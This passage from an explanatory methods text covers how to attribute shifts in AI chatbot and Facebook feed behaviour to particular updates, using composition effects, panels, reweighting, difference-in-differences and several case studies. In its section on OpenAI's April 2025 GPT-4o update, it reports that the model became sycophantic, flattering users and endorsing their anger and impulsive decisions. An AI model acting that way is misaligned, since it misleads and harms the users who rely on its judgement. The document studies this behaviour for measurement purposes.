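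In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for healthcare and wellness, and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Modest shifts in topic can therefore change the overall rate. If 5% of all conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least a third of a percentage point.

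Sharma and colleagues tracked disempowerment potential in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary chats. Disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. They applied the same classifier to every month, so a change in classifier cannot explain the increase.

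The topics with the highest rates also became more common, which would have raised the average rate even if Claude had not changed. But the rates within those topics rose too, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that a shift in topics cannot fully explain the increase.

Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the new models, for good reasons. It happened over several months rather than all at once at the release. Signs of user vulnerability, such as acute distress, also became much more common. People may have grown more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or different people may have been giving feedback. The researchers think it less likely that users' lives had become harder, because they would not expect that to produce such a clear trend. New models could also have contributed indirectly by attracting different users and changing how people behaved.

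Using rated conversations adds another composition change, because better models give people fewer reasons to complain about basic failures. Suppose 60 of 1,000 rated conversations show disempowerment potential, and 400 others are complaints about basic failures. If a new model halves those complaints, the total falls to 800 and the rate of disempowerment potential rises from 6% to 7.5%, even though the count is still 60. This can also happen within one topic, since people complain about bad health answers as well as bad code. The rise within topics is therefore good evidence against a simple shift from coding to relationships, but much weaker evidence that Claude began to answer the same requests differently.

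### Following the same people

One remedy is to follow a fixed panel of users before and after an update, so that new arrivals cannot affect the average. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) assembled something close to this in *Bowling with ChatGPT* by asking 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The histories contained 825,000 exchanges dating back to December 2022.

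Although the panel kept the same people, their requests changed a great deal. Karnam and colleagues measured the variety of each person's topics with the Shannon index, which is higher when someone spreads their requests more evenly over more topics. The index rose from about 1.0 in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, to 1.7 by mid-2025. The share of conversations about programming was 52% lower on GPT-4o than on the earlier GPT-3.5, and the share about health was 33% higher. GPT-4o may have contributed to these changes, but people also broaden their use as they gain experience. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month.

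Panels can still provide clear evidence when the change is large enough. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as claims to feel glad, rose from 30% in mid-2024 to around 60% by the end of their data. Such language is more common when people treat ChatGPT as a companion, but companion use grew only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's exchanges. Even if every companion reply had used human-like language and no other reply had, that growth would explain only 3.4 points of the roughly 30-point rise. The pattern was also similar across topics. ChatGPT's way of writing almost certainly changed, but the rise was gradual and so does not tie the change to one update.

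Panels also lose members, and the losses are rarely random. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users ask difficult questions and get faulty answers 30% of the time, while the other 900 get faulty answers 10% of the time. The average is 12%. If the 100 stop using the chatbot shortly after an update, the average among the remaining users is 10%, and the update appears to have improved the answers even if it changed nothing. Comparing only people present in both periods avoids this error, but the result then describes only people who stayed.

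Those people can be very unusual. To join the study by Karnam and colleagues, people needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 837 of the 2.6 million users in WildChat, or about 0.03%, would have qualified, and nearly 95% had only one conversation. WildChat exaggerates the contrast because it attracts more one-off visitors than ChatGPT does. Still, a panel of regular users will miss how an update affects casual users.

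Comparing people with similar experience of the system helps account for how users change as they learn to use it. For example, the analyst could compare users in their third month before the update with different users in their third month after it. This brings back the problem of changes in who uses the system, though in a milder form, because people who joined at different times may have joined for different reasons.

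### Reweighting the requests

Another remedy keeps all the users and holds the mix of requests fixed in the calculation. The analyst takes the rates from after the update and weights them by the shares from before it:

A* = Σ s_i(before)·r_i(after)

In the health and coding example, this gives 0.3 × 22 + 0.7 × 6 = 10.8%, so the rise from the original 9.5% is 1.3 points instead of 4.5.

Reweighting can miss a change in what people ask if the request types are too broad. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, health questions ranged from skin care to medication doses and the interpretation of symptoms. Suppose faulty claims appear in 10% of answers about general wellness and 40% of answers about symptoms, and that a third of health questions are about symptoms. The overall rate for health questions is then 20%. If the share about symptoms rises to 40%, the overall rate rises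 to 22% with no change in the model. This is the same increase that the earlier example treated as a real change in the answers, and reweighting by broad topic would not remove it.

The study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan contains a real case of this kind. In India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the split between work and non-work use had barely moved since mid-2024, but counting coursework separately showed that personal use had grown steadily. An analyst who reweighted by work and non-work use would have found almost nothing to correct.

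Dividing requests into finer types reduces this problem but leaves fewer answers in each type, which makes the rates noisier. Finer types are also harder to assign correctly, and mistakes weaken the correction. In the two-type example, if only the mix changes, a perfect adjustment would remove the whole 3-point rise. If the classifier puts one request in ten into the wrong type, the adjusted average still rises by about 1.1 points. In the conversations Karnam and colleagues checked, their topic labels agreed with human judgement 70% of the time. Many of the errors were probably between similar topics, which would weaken the correction less.

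### When people change their prompts

People may change their requests after an update even when their goal stays the same. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to different versions of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and asked them to write at least ten prompts to reproduce a target image as closely as possible. People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than those using DALL-E 2.

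The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. If Q(m, p) is the average similarity that model m achieves with prompts p, the total gain splits into

[Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts)] + [Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts)]

The first bracket, the gain from the model alone, was 51% of the total. The other 49% came from people writing prompts that suited the new model better. A before-and-after comparison of the same users would combine the two, so crediting the whole gain to the model would make its direct effect look about twice as large as it was.

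Looking only at the first few days after an update may not avoid this, because people in the experiment adapted within a 25-minute session. They had a cash bonus to aim for and saw the result of each attempt immediately, so most chatbot users probably adapt more slowly, but a week may still be long enough for them to adapt.

Users can also hide a change by adapting to it. If an update makes a chatbot's answers too brief, users may start asking for more detail, and the average answer length may soon return to its old level. The chatbot would still answer the same request more briefly than before, and users would need more effort to get similar answers.

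### When the update changes the mix

Adjusting for a change in the mix of users and requests makes sense when the mix would have changed anyway, but it is harder to justify when the update caused the change. In late 2017, Facebook began showing fewer viral videos, and its executives said that daily use in the United States and Canada fell because people saw less of what had brought them to the site. An analyst who held the audience fixed would leave out part of the feed change's effect.

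ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a similar case. Multimedia requests have since risen to 7.8% of messages worldwide. To answer the developer's question, an analyst should set aside the extra image requests and compare answers to requests people were already making. If the new version can do things the old one could not, some requests have no earlier rate, so the decomposition cannot classify their contribution as either rates or mix. For the regulator's question, the extra requests belong in the total, because people are now receiving images they would not otherwise have received.

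But the update may not account for all of the increase. According to OpenAI, multimedia use had been rising throughout the year. The analyst can treat the mix of requests as an outcome and project its old trend forward. Suppose multimedia had been 5% of messages in March and was growing by 0.2 points a month. It would have reached 5.6% by June without the update, so 2.2 points of the observed 7.8% would be attributed to the update. If some behaviour appeared in 30% of multimedia answers and 10% of others, those extra requests would raise the behaviour's overall rate by about 0.4 points. The analyst would include that amount in the update's total effect and adjust for the rest of the rise in multimedia use as an ordinary composition change.

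This calculation requires the other conditions to hold for the mix of users and questions as well as for the answers. A launch usually comes with publicity, and usage figures do not show whether people came for the new features or because they had seen the advertising.

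## Undisclosed changes and changes made together

The fourth condition is that nothing else affecting the outcome changed at the same time. An advertising campaign that starts on launch day breaks it, and so does a second change to the system itself. A researcher may never suspect a second change that the company doesn't disclose. When the company announces several changes close together, the researcher knows about the problem but usually cannot separate their effects with one time series.

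### What one series can separate

Suppose a provider retrains a chatbot's model and also rewrites its system prompt. A segmented regression can give each change its own switch:

Y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·D_t + c2·E_t + e_t

D_t turns on with the retrained model and E_t with the new prompt, so b2 is the jump from the model and c2 is the jump from the prompt. If both changes happen on the same day, D_t equals E_t in every period, and we can estimate only the sum b2 + c2, however much data we have. A rise of 5 points could be 5 from the model and none from the prompt, or 9 from the model and −4 from the prompt.

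Different dates help separate the effects of two changes if the dates are far enough apart. Suppose a weekly series has no trend and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 20 weeks before the first change, two weeks between the changes and 20 weeks after the second, the 95% interval is about ±0.6 points for the combined effect but ±1.5 points for each separate effect. With ten weeks between the changes, the interval for each effect falls to about ±0.8 points. In the two-week case, both separate estimates depend on the two readings between the changes. If random error makes those readings high on average, the first effect is overestimated and the second is underestimated by the same amount.

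Two changes can also interact. Suppose 10% of answers flatter the user before the changes, either change alone would raise this to 11%, and both together raise it to 18%. Undoing either one would then remove 7 of the 8 added percentage points. Even if all four rates are known, there is no single correct way to divide the 8 points between the two changes.

When the second change is undisclosed, the analyst leaves out c2·E_t, and the estimate of b2 absorbs that change's effect. The standard error does not show the resulting bias.

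### Four announcements around January 2018

What people call Facebook's 2018 change was several changes. The company announced four within about two months:

| Announced | Posts affected | Where it began |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Posts that beg for likes, shares or comments rank lower | Posts in English |
| 11 January 2018 | Posts from friends, and posts that start conversations, rank higher | No limit announced |
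| 19 January 2018 | News from sources that users trust ranks higher | United States |
| 29 January 2018 | News from local publishers ranks higher | United States |

*Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) described the December change. Facebook's staff had sorted hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model that recognises "engagement bait", such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" The company began demoting individual posts that week. Over the following weeks, it phased in stricter penalties for pages that repeatedly used the tactic, so these penalties probably overlapped with the January changes.

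The December change may also have altered the effect of the January one. Giving comments more weight would normally help a page whose posts beg for them. But Mosseri said in the 11 January announcement that Facebook would keep demoting such posts, which would remove some or all of that advantage. The effect of the new weights therefore depended on how well Facebook detected these posts.

Mosseri (2018) introduced the trusted-sources change to make sure that the news people saw, "while less overall, is high quality". Facebook had surveyed a representative sample of its American users about which news sources they knew and trusted, and it planned to start testing their answers in ranking the following week. Publications that scored low in the survey could lose distribution. Ten days later, *More Local News on Facebook* (Hardiman and Brown, 2018) announced a ranking change for local news. A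 publisher counted as local if the readers who clicked on its links lived close together, and its stories could then rank higher for people in the area who followed it or whose friends shared them.

One would expect the trusted-sources change to lower the low-rated share of clicks, but the effect of the friends-first change is much harder to predict. According to Nieman Lab's *Facebook says it will prioritize local news in its feed* (2018), Facebook expected news to drop from 5% to 4% of the average feed. If a quarter of that news had come from low-rated sources, cutting only those sources would have lowered their share of news from 25% to about 6%, while cutting only better sources would have raised it to 31%. An even cut would have left it at 25%.

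The drop that Fraxanet and colleagues found in March 2018 therefore cannot be attributed to the friends-first change, or to that change and the demotion of bait together. Clicks on CNN rose while several low-rated sites lost nearly all of theirs, which fits either a ranking based on trust or the removal of viral posts that few people discussed. Three of the four announcements fall in the same calendar month, so monthly data cannot separate them.

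The changes started at different times across countries and languages, which makes it possible to partly separate their effects. In February 2018, American users had all four changes. British users had only the demotion of bait and the friends-first change, because Facebook did not extend trusted sources to Britain until July. Users reading German posts probably had only the friends-first change, since Facebook extended the demotion of bait to German some time before 4 April. Suppose the low-rated share had fallen by 8 points in the United States, 5 in Britain and 3 in Germany. The 3-point difference between the United States and Britain would be the combined effect of trusted sources and local news, and the 2-point difference between Britain and Germany would be the effect of demoting bait. This assumes that each change has the same effect everywhere, which is doubtful for countries with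 such different newspapers.

Facebook again announced several changes together on 7 January 2025. Talaga and colleagues record four separate changes from that announcement, which relaxed the company's moderation rules and ended its policy of showing less political content. They estimate that reactions per news post were about 85% higher in the final period of their data, which starts shortly before that date, than in the previous period. The moderation and ranking changes could both have helped news outlets, especially low-quality ones, so the rise does not measure the effect of the ranking change alone.

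### An experiment during 63 emergency changes

In 2020, Facebook made a large set of changes while outside academics were running an experiment on its feed with the company's cooperation. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra et al., 2023) reports the experiment's results, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises its design. The researchers recruited adult American users in August through invitations at the top of their feeds. They randomly assigned some to a feed with the newest posts first and left the rest with Facebook's usual ranking. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, a period that included the presidential election on 3 November.

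People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook than people with the ranked feed. The share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher, and their exposure to uncivil content was almost half lower. The experiment found no significant effect on political polarisation, election knowledge or political participation. Many readers took this as evidence that Facebook's ranking protected people from misinformation and did little to divide them.

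However, the ranking during the experiment differed from Facebook's usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook introduced 63 emergency or "break-glass" changes during the experiment, in part to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Some of this was public at the time, as Axios' *Facebook confirms new steps to curb election misinformation* (2020) reported two days after the election that the company was temporarily demoting posts with election misinformation and limiting the reach of livestreams. But the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of research partnerships between academics and platforms, says the original papers did not explicitly mention the measures.

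Bagchi and colleagues used Facebook's URL dataset to see whether the ordinary feed had changed. They counted weekly views of links to more than a thousand news sources and classed a source as untrustworthy if the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check rated its factual reporting mixed or lower. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Ratings from NewsGuard gave similar results. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

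Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that Guess and colleagues had already warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. *Science*, which had published the paper, printed the criticism in September 2024. It also ran an editorial warning that the emergency measures may have influenced the conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

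The comparison remains sound for the period it covered. Random assignment produced two similar groups, and the election and the news affected both over the same dates. The experiment measured the difference between a chronological feed and the feed Facebook actually ran in those three months. The emergency changes did not bias that measurement, but because of them it does not show how Facebook's ranking performs in an ordinary month.

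The figures in the dispute give a rough idea of that number. The untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so if the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed averaged 59.1 over the 91 days. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% from election day, 3 November, they affected 51 of those days. Without them, the ranked feed would have averaged about 68, and the gap would have been 32% instead of 41%. If they had been in force for the whole experiment, the gap without them would have been 22%. To account for the whole gap, the changes would have had to cut the untrustworthy share by about 73% from election day, three times the estimated effect. On these figures, the usual ranking would still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did, but the gap would have been narrower.

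This calculation relies on several assumptions. The two studies define untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted every post from a source with at least two reports for misinformation, regardless of the post's content. The emergency changes may also have affected the chronological feed indirectly. If fewer people saw a false story in their ranked feeds, fewer would have reshared it to friends with chronological feeds. Without the changes, the chronological figure would then have been higher too, and the gap would have shrunk less.

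The 24% estimate comes from a comparison over time, which is a weaker design than the experiment it was used to criticise. The election, the weeks of dispute over its result and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 all fall inside or next to the period. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation could have inflated the apparent drop. The experiment's own records could provide a better test. Comparing its two groups before 3 November and again afterwards would show whether the gap between them widened when the emergency changes came in.

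Other evidence also suggests that the measures changed what people saw. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), which Guess co-wrote, traced about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. The spread and reach of misinformation fell sharply during periods of aggressive moderation around the election, and political content fell less. Talaga and colleagues summarise a study of 1.3 million Americans' web browsing that found a smaller effect. One measure in November 2020 reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but hardly affected their monthly traffic.

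The academic researchers on the billion-post study asked Meta for more details about the measures and did not receive them, even though they were part of the collaboration. Bagchi and colleagues note that the researchers had registered their experiment in advance, while platforms do not register ranking changes at all. A company that knows it is under study could therefore adjust its algorithm to look better. The emergency measures had an obvious other purpose, but outsiders cannot rule out that motive in general.

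An interrupted time series would have been much less reliable here than the experiment was. A researcher who didn't know about the 63 changes would have seen the share of views going to untrustworthy content fall in early November and might have concluded that people lost interest in dubious political stories after voting.

### What AI providers disclose

Talaga and colleagues could compile their list of 399 changes from Facebook's public announcements. To see how much of a similar record exists for AI systems, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models to programmers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They answered 29 questions about each company, using public documents and ordinary access to its programming interface. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

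An alias is a model name that the provider can redirect to a newer version, which matters when dating a change.

| Public information | Companies that provide it |
|---|---|
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| An identifier documented as a pinned snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on behaviour changes in existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 of 9 |
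| Chatbot updates in the developers' changelog | 1 of 7 |
| The dated snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The last two rows cover only the seven companies with a chatbot comparable to their programming interface. The third row has a range because the paper's text and its scoring code don't match.

None of the seven companies discloses which snapshot its chatbot is running. A researcher with chat histories cannot safely take update dates from a company's developer changelog, because the chatbot may have a different version, system prompt or filter from the programming interface. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in that changelog.

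DeepSeek is a better case for outside researchers than its reputation as an example of drift suggests, because its release notes give dates for all ten releases behind the name deepseek-chat over nineteen months. In one of those releases, however, DeepSeek merged its general and coding models into DeepSeek V2.5 and pointed both old names, deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder, to the new model. Measurements taken under the two names had tracked different systems and now tracked the same one, so each series could have jumped for a different reason.

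Companies document launches and price changes much more thoroughly than changes in the behaviour of existing models, so researchers looking for the cause of a break will find launches more easily and tend to blame them too often. This risk remains even when the launch date is known exactly. If a provider makes one undisclosed change every four weeks on average, at random times, the chance that at least one falls within a week of a given launch is about 39%. At one every eight weeks, it is still 22%. The real rates are not public.

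The scorecard measures what companies disclose, not how often they change things, so a low score is not evidence of many silent updates. One person did the scoring, but the co-author checked the evidence for each answer. The zero for chatbot snapshots is probably reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to every zero.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI made several changes to GPT-4o at once without initially disclosing the details. According to the account it published on 2 May, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The update changed how the model took account of user feedback and memory, and added fresher data. OpenAI had also trained the model with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have made ChatGPT sycophantic,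 so that it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

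A daily series of ChatGPT's answers would probably have shown the episode clearly, provided it measured flattery. Suppose 10% of answers had been sycophantic before and 30% were from Friday to Monday. The averages would have been:

| Period covered by each reading | Highest reading |
|---|---|
| One day | 30% |
| One week, Monday to Sunday | 18.6% |
| One month | 12.7% |

A threefold increase would have looked like random noise in monthly data. Weekly data would have shown two raised readings. A segmented regression with a term for a permanent jump in late April would have found almost no effect, because the rate soon returned to 10%.

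The daily series would have pointed to the model update as the general cause, because hundreds of millions of people would not have started asking for flattery on a Friday and stopped the following Tuesday. But it could not have shown whether the new reward signal, the use of memory or the fresher data was responsible. A researcher would most likely have blamed "the new model", which is true but of little help in preventing a repeat. Comparing people who had memory switched off with those who had it on would have narrowed the possibilities. If flattery had risen equally in both groups, memory could not have been necessary for the increase.

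The recovery also involved two changes made close together. OpenAI changed the prompt only hours before it began to withdraw the update, so either could have caused a fall in Monday's reading. Hourly data might have separated their effects. Withdrawing an update is otherwise a useful test of its effect, but the prompt change obscures the cause of the first part of the recovery.

OpenAI released the update even though it had more evidence than a time series collected outside the company would provide. Its automated evaluations and small randomised trials had looked good, and people in the trials seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The deployment tests did not measure sycophancy directly, so even a perfectly designed comparison based on them would have missed the problem.

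### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's trouble later that year involved no new version of the affected models. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite it as an example of behaviour that changed while the programming interface stayed the same. Anthropic's post-mortem describes three overlapping faults:

| Began | Fault | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers |
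| 25 August | A server setting corrupted the choice of words | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| 25 August | New code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that prepares the model to run on its chips | Worse answers, mainly from Claude Haiku 3.5 |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic removed the setting that caused the corrupted words on 2 September and began fixing the other faults on 4 September.

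A researcher tracking Claude's answers from outside Anthropic would probably have dated the start of the routing fault more than three weeks too late. Suppose 5% of answers normally contained a serious error, and 20% did when a request went to the wrong server. At first, the overall rate would have been 5.12%. The researcher would have needed more than 500,000 independent answers on each side of the start date to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise in a simple comparison. In the worst hour, the rate would have reached 7.4%, and 1,600 answers on each side would have been enough. The break would therefore have appeared at the end of August, when Anthropic redistributed the model's traffic without changing the model.

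By then the other two faults had also begun, and an average error rate would have combined all three. Even a researcher who correctly dated the start of the routing fault to 5 August could have wrongly blamed Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released that day. A rise in errors when Anthropic rearranged its traffic could also have misled a researcher into thinking that the company was cutting quality to save computing power. Some users suspected this, and Anthropic denied ever doing it.

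Anthropic's engineers, who had the internal records, also took weeks to find the causes. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and the company's own evaluations missed much of what users reported. Averages also hid how unevenly the routing fault affected users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others got none.

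Choosing an outcome that only one change should affect can separate changes that share a date. For example, one of the faults put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. A daily count of those answers would have jumped on 25 August and fallen back after 2 September, regardless of the routing fault. The same approach might have worked for Facebook in 2018. The number of posts with phrases such as "LIKE this if" that reached people's feeds would mainly have reflected the demotion of bait, and the share of views going to nearby newspapers would mainly have reflected the local-news change. These measures would have shown whether and when each of the two changes took effect, but not which change moved overall news quality.

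### Cases from 2026

Chishti and colleagues may have encountered an undisclosed change while testing seven Claude models. They gave the models 25 programming prompts through the web interface, which does not show the exact version, and ran each prompt three to five times. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, while Sonnet 4.5's results stayed the same. The researchers suggest Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without notice.

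Chance is at least as good an explanation. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and if its code fails one time in ten, five runs will all pass 59% of the time. All five will pass on the first day and at least one will fail on the second 24% of the time. With 25 prompts like that, about six would show this pattern even if nothing had changed. The real failure rates were probably lower for most prompts, but a single reversal is very weak evidence of a change.

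The retirement of Claude 3 Haiku was a clearer 2026 event. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic stopped offering the model through its own programming interface on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. An app developer who depended on the model had to choose between a new model and a new host. A new model usually needs new prompts, and a new host may use different filters or run the model at a different numerical precision. Microsoft's cloud, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Someone studying the app's answers would have an exact, public date for the April retirement, but several changes could explain a shift around that date.

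Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log changes to system prompts, filters, retrieval and routing within a fixed time. With such a log, outsiders would have known the dates of many of the changes in these cases, though not of faults the provider had not yet noticed. They still could not have separated the effects of changes made on the same day. A provider could separate the effects of a new model and a new prompt by releasing them several weeks apart, but few companies would delay a release to help researchers. Giving the new prompt to a random half of users on launch day would separate the two effects without a delay.

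## Comparison series, reversals and placebo dates

The fifth condition is that the old trend would have continued without the change. When everyone gets the new version, researchers can't observe what would have happened without it, so they need indirect evidence. They can follow a similar series that the change did not affect, check what happens when the company undoes the change, or repeat the analysis for a date when the company changed nothing.

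Without such evidence, even a long, steady trend can mislead. In July 2000, Florida stopped requiring insured motorcyclists aged 21 or over to wear helmets. Motorcycle deaths there had been falling since 1975, but they jumped after the repeal and kept rising, and several studies attributed the increase to the repeal. In *Challenges to validity in single-group interrupted time series analysis*, Linden compared Florida with states that had not repealed a helmet law in those years. Motorcycle deaths in those states also began rising in 2000, as more people across the country registered motorcycles. Linden calls this a complete rebuttal, which goes a little too far because the comparison rescales each series by its own average and spread. A state where deaths doubled could therefore show the same curve as one where they rose by a fifth.

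A comparison can also strengthen the case for an effect. California's cigarette sales fell about as fast between 1983 and 1989 as after Proposition 99, an anti-smoking measure that took effect in 1989. California's sales alone therefore gave little reason to credit the measure. But sales in Colorado, Idaho and Montana, which had closely followed California's until 1989, fell much more slowly afterwards.

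### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences turns such a comparison into a number:

effect = (U_after − U_before) − (C_after − C_before)

U is the average of the series that got the change, and C is the average of the comparison series. Suppose the share of answers citing a news source rises from 12% to 17% at a chatbot after an update, and from 20% to 22% over the same period at a chatbot that had no update. U rises by 5 points and C by 2, so the estimated effect is 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points.

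The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the two chatbots and anything that moved both by the same amount, such as a busy month for news. It doesn't remove anything else that affected only one of them, and the estimate will be wrong if the update to the first chatbot also changes what happens at the second. The subtraction also assumes that the gap between them would have stayed the same without the update. If the gap had already been growing by 0.1 points a week, comparing averages over the 20 weeks before and after the update would add a false 2 points. An analyst can fit a segmented regression to the gap, but this assumes that the gap would have kept growing at its old rate.

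The estimated effect also depends on whether outside events are assumed to move both chatbots' rates by the same number of points or by the same percentage. The second chatbot's rate rose by a tenth. If outside events raised the first chatbot's rate by the same percentage, they would account for a rise from 12% to 13.2%, and the estimated effect of the update would be 3.8 points. It is often unclear from the data which assumption is better.

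A comparison series adds its own random variation. If both series have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the gap between them is σ·√(2(1 − r)). At a correlation of 0.9, the gap is less than half as noisy as either series. At 0.2, it is about a quarter noisier, so a weakly correlated comparison series may reduce bias but make the estimate less precise.

### News and non-news pages

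To measure the effect of Facebook's reduction of news, Talaga and colleagues compared their 40 news organisations with 21 pages that had nothing to do with news, including those of Walmart, Chipotle, the NFL and Netflix. Reactions vary enormously between pages, so they worked with ratios:

effect = (news after ÷ news before) ÷ (non-news after ÷ non-news before)

Average reactions per news post fell by 78%, from 2,395 between April 2020 and March 2021 to 517 between mid-2023 and spring 2024. Over the same period, average reactions per post on the non-news pages rose by 78%, from 4,438 to 7,879. If news had kept pace with the other pages, it would have reached about 4,250 reactions per post. The actual figure was 88% below that, with a 95% interval from 78% to 93%. The first period included a presidential election, which might have exaggerated the fall, but using the average for 2016 to early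 2021 as the baseline gives almost the same result, 87%.

The same calculation for individual breaks is much less precise:

| Break | News | Non-news | News relative to non-news (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | −21% | +9% | −28% (−65% to +50%) |
| April 2022 | −34% | +49% | −56% (−78% to −10%) |
| Mid-2023 | −38% | +44% | −57% (−79% to −12%) |
| December 2024 | +85% | +6% | +74% (−17% to +266%) |

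The comparison is of little use for 2018 because the interval includes both a severe loss and a large gain. The breaks in 2022 and 2023 are clearer.

Talaga and colleagues tested whether the two groups moved in parallel before 2021, since no one can test directly whether they would have done so afterwards. They found no significant difference (p = 0.42), which is modest support for parallel trends because the test could have missed a fairly large difference. Across the March 2017 break, for example, the interval for news relative to non-news ran from −58% to +84%. Even a divergence of that size would be small compared with the roughly eightfold gap that opened later.

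They also checked other explanations for the fall in reactions. News organisations kept posting at a stable rate, and there was almost no correlation between the number of posts in a week and the reactions each one got. Facebook's American user base grew, and the share of Americans using the platform for news rose from 28% to 32%. Surveys found a drop of 7% to 10% in interest in news, far too small to explain the fall in reactions. Other social platforms sent a fairly steady number of visitors to news sites while referrals from Facebook declined. For a subset of the outlets, total website visitors fell only slightly, and the demotion itself could have caused part of that fall, since some of those visitors came from Facebook.

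The cause therefore must have affected news more than other pages, and Facebook more than other platforms. The company's announced policy fits this pattern well. But people may also have lost interest in reading news on Facebook in particular. That explanation is harder to rule out, because a ranking that responds to users' behaviour would then have shown them less news even without the policy.

### When the comparison pages share the feed

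The policy may also have affected the comparison pages. Feed space is limited, so when Facebook demotes news, other posts move up. If the non-news pages gained reactions because they took places that news had occupied, subtracting their gain counts part of the demotion twice. If their whole 78% rise came from this freed space, the effect on news would be its unadjusted fall, also 78%, rather than 88%.

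Freed space alone probably can't explain such a large rise. In 2018, Facebook expected news to make up about 4% of the average feed. Removing 78% of that and sharing the space evenly among all other posts would have given each about 3% more room. To produce a 78% rise, Facebook would have had to give the space mainly to public pages like these 21. Something else probably helped these pages, and it is unclear whether it would also have helped news. If Facebook had begun to favour entertainment, for example, the non-news pages wouldn't reliably show how news would otherwise have performed. The evidence for a large fall in news reactions is much stronger than the evidence for the 88% figure.

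### What happened when the policy ended

A reversal tests the same explanation again. If an unrelated event caused the original fall, a second unrelated event would have to cause a recovery just when the company withdrew its policy. After Facebook announced on 7 January 2025 that it would stop reducing political content, average reactions to news rose from 633 to 1,193 per post, while those on the non-news pages barely changed.

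The recovery is weaker evidence than it first appears. It is statistically significant for news alone but not relative to the non-news pages (last row of the table). The final period begins on 9 December and covers less than ten weeks, so more than 40% of it came before the announcement. It also includes Donald Trump's second inauguration, which could have raised interest in news by itself.

Talaga and colleagues estimate that reactions rose by 166% for medium-quality outlets in 2025, the only clear increase. The rises of 61% for low-quality outlets and 57% for high-quality ones were not significant. These estimates do not support their claim that the increase went especially to low-quality outlets.

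Reactions to news were still 44% below their average for 2016 to early 2021. This incomplete recovery is only weak evidence that the policy didn't cause the fall, because reversing a ranking change does not undo all its effects. Some readers will have found their news elsewhere, and outlets that closed, as LittleThings did in 2018, do not reopen.

### Facebook against Twitter

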